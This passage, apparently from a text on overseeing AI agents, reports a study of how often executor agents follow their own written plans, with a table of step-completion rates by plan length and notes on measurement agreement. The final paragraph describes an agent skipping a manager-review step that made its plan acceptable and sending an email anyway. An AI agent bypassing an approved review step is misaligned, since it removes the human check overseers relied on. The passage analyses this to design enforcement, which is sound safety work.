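Even a correct verdict covers only the plan's text, and the agent may not follow the plan. Oota and colleagues tested whether agents do by having models write a plan and then including it in the prompt of an executor, which chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Nothing forced the executor to follow the plan. A program checked whether the executor had carried out every planned step in order, allowing extra actions in between.

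The table shows how often Qwen3.6-35B did so, overall and for plans of three lengths.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household (ALFWorld) | 23.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 36.1% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 23.5% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
| Websites (WebArena) | 42.2% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% |

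Across the three models in the study, the overall rate ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena. Longer plans give an agent more chances to depart from them, and the rate declined with plan length. On Mind2Web, the decline was about what would result if the agent had an independent 77% chance of following each step. The decline was much steeper on the household tasks.

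These rates are approximate because it is often unclear whether an action counts as carrying out a step. On 100 household runs, the program's agreement with each of two human annotators was low (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34), and the annotators' agreement with each other was only slightly higher (0.35).

An agent can be right to depart from a plan, since it may have learned something that makes a step unnecessary. Completing a plan is also different from completing the task. With an executor that split household tasks into subgoals, DeepSeek-V4 finished every declared step in only 37% of tasks but succeeded in 84%. With an executor that followed a fixed plan without revising it, the same model finished every step in 59% of tasks and succeeded in 56%, only slightly better than the 48% it achieved when free to ignore the plan.

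When the verdict acts as a gate, the agent can still skip the step that made the plan acceptable. A judge might approve a version of the supplier plan because a manager reviews the comparison before it is emailed in step 5. If the executor treats the plan as advice, it can send the email without that review, so the executor has to enforce the approval rule for SEND.
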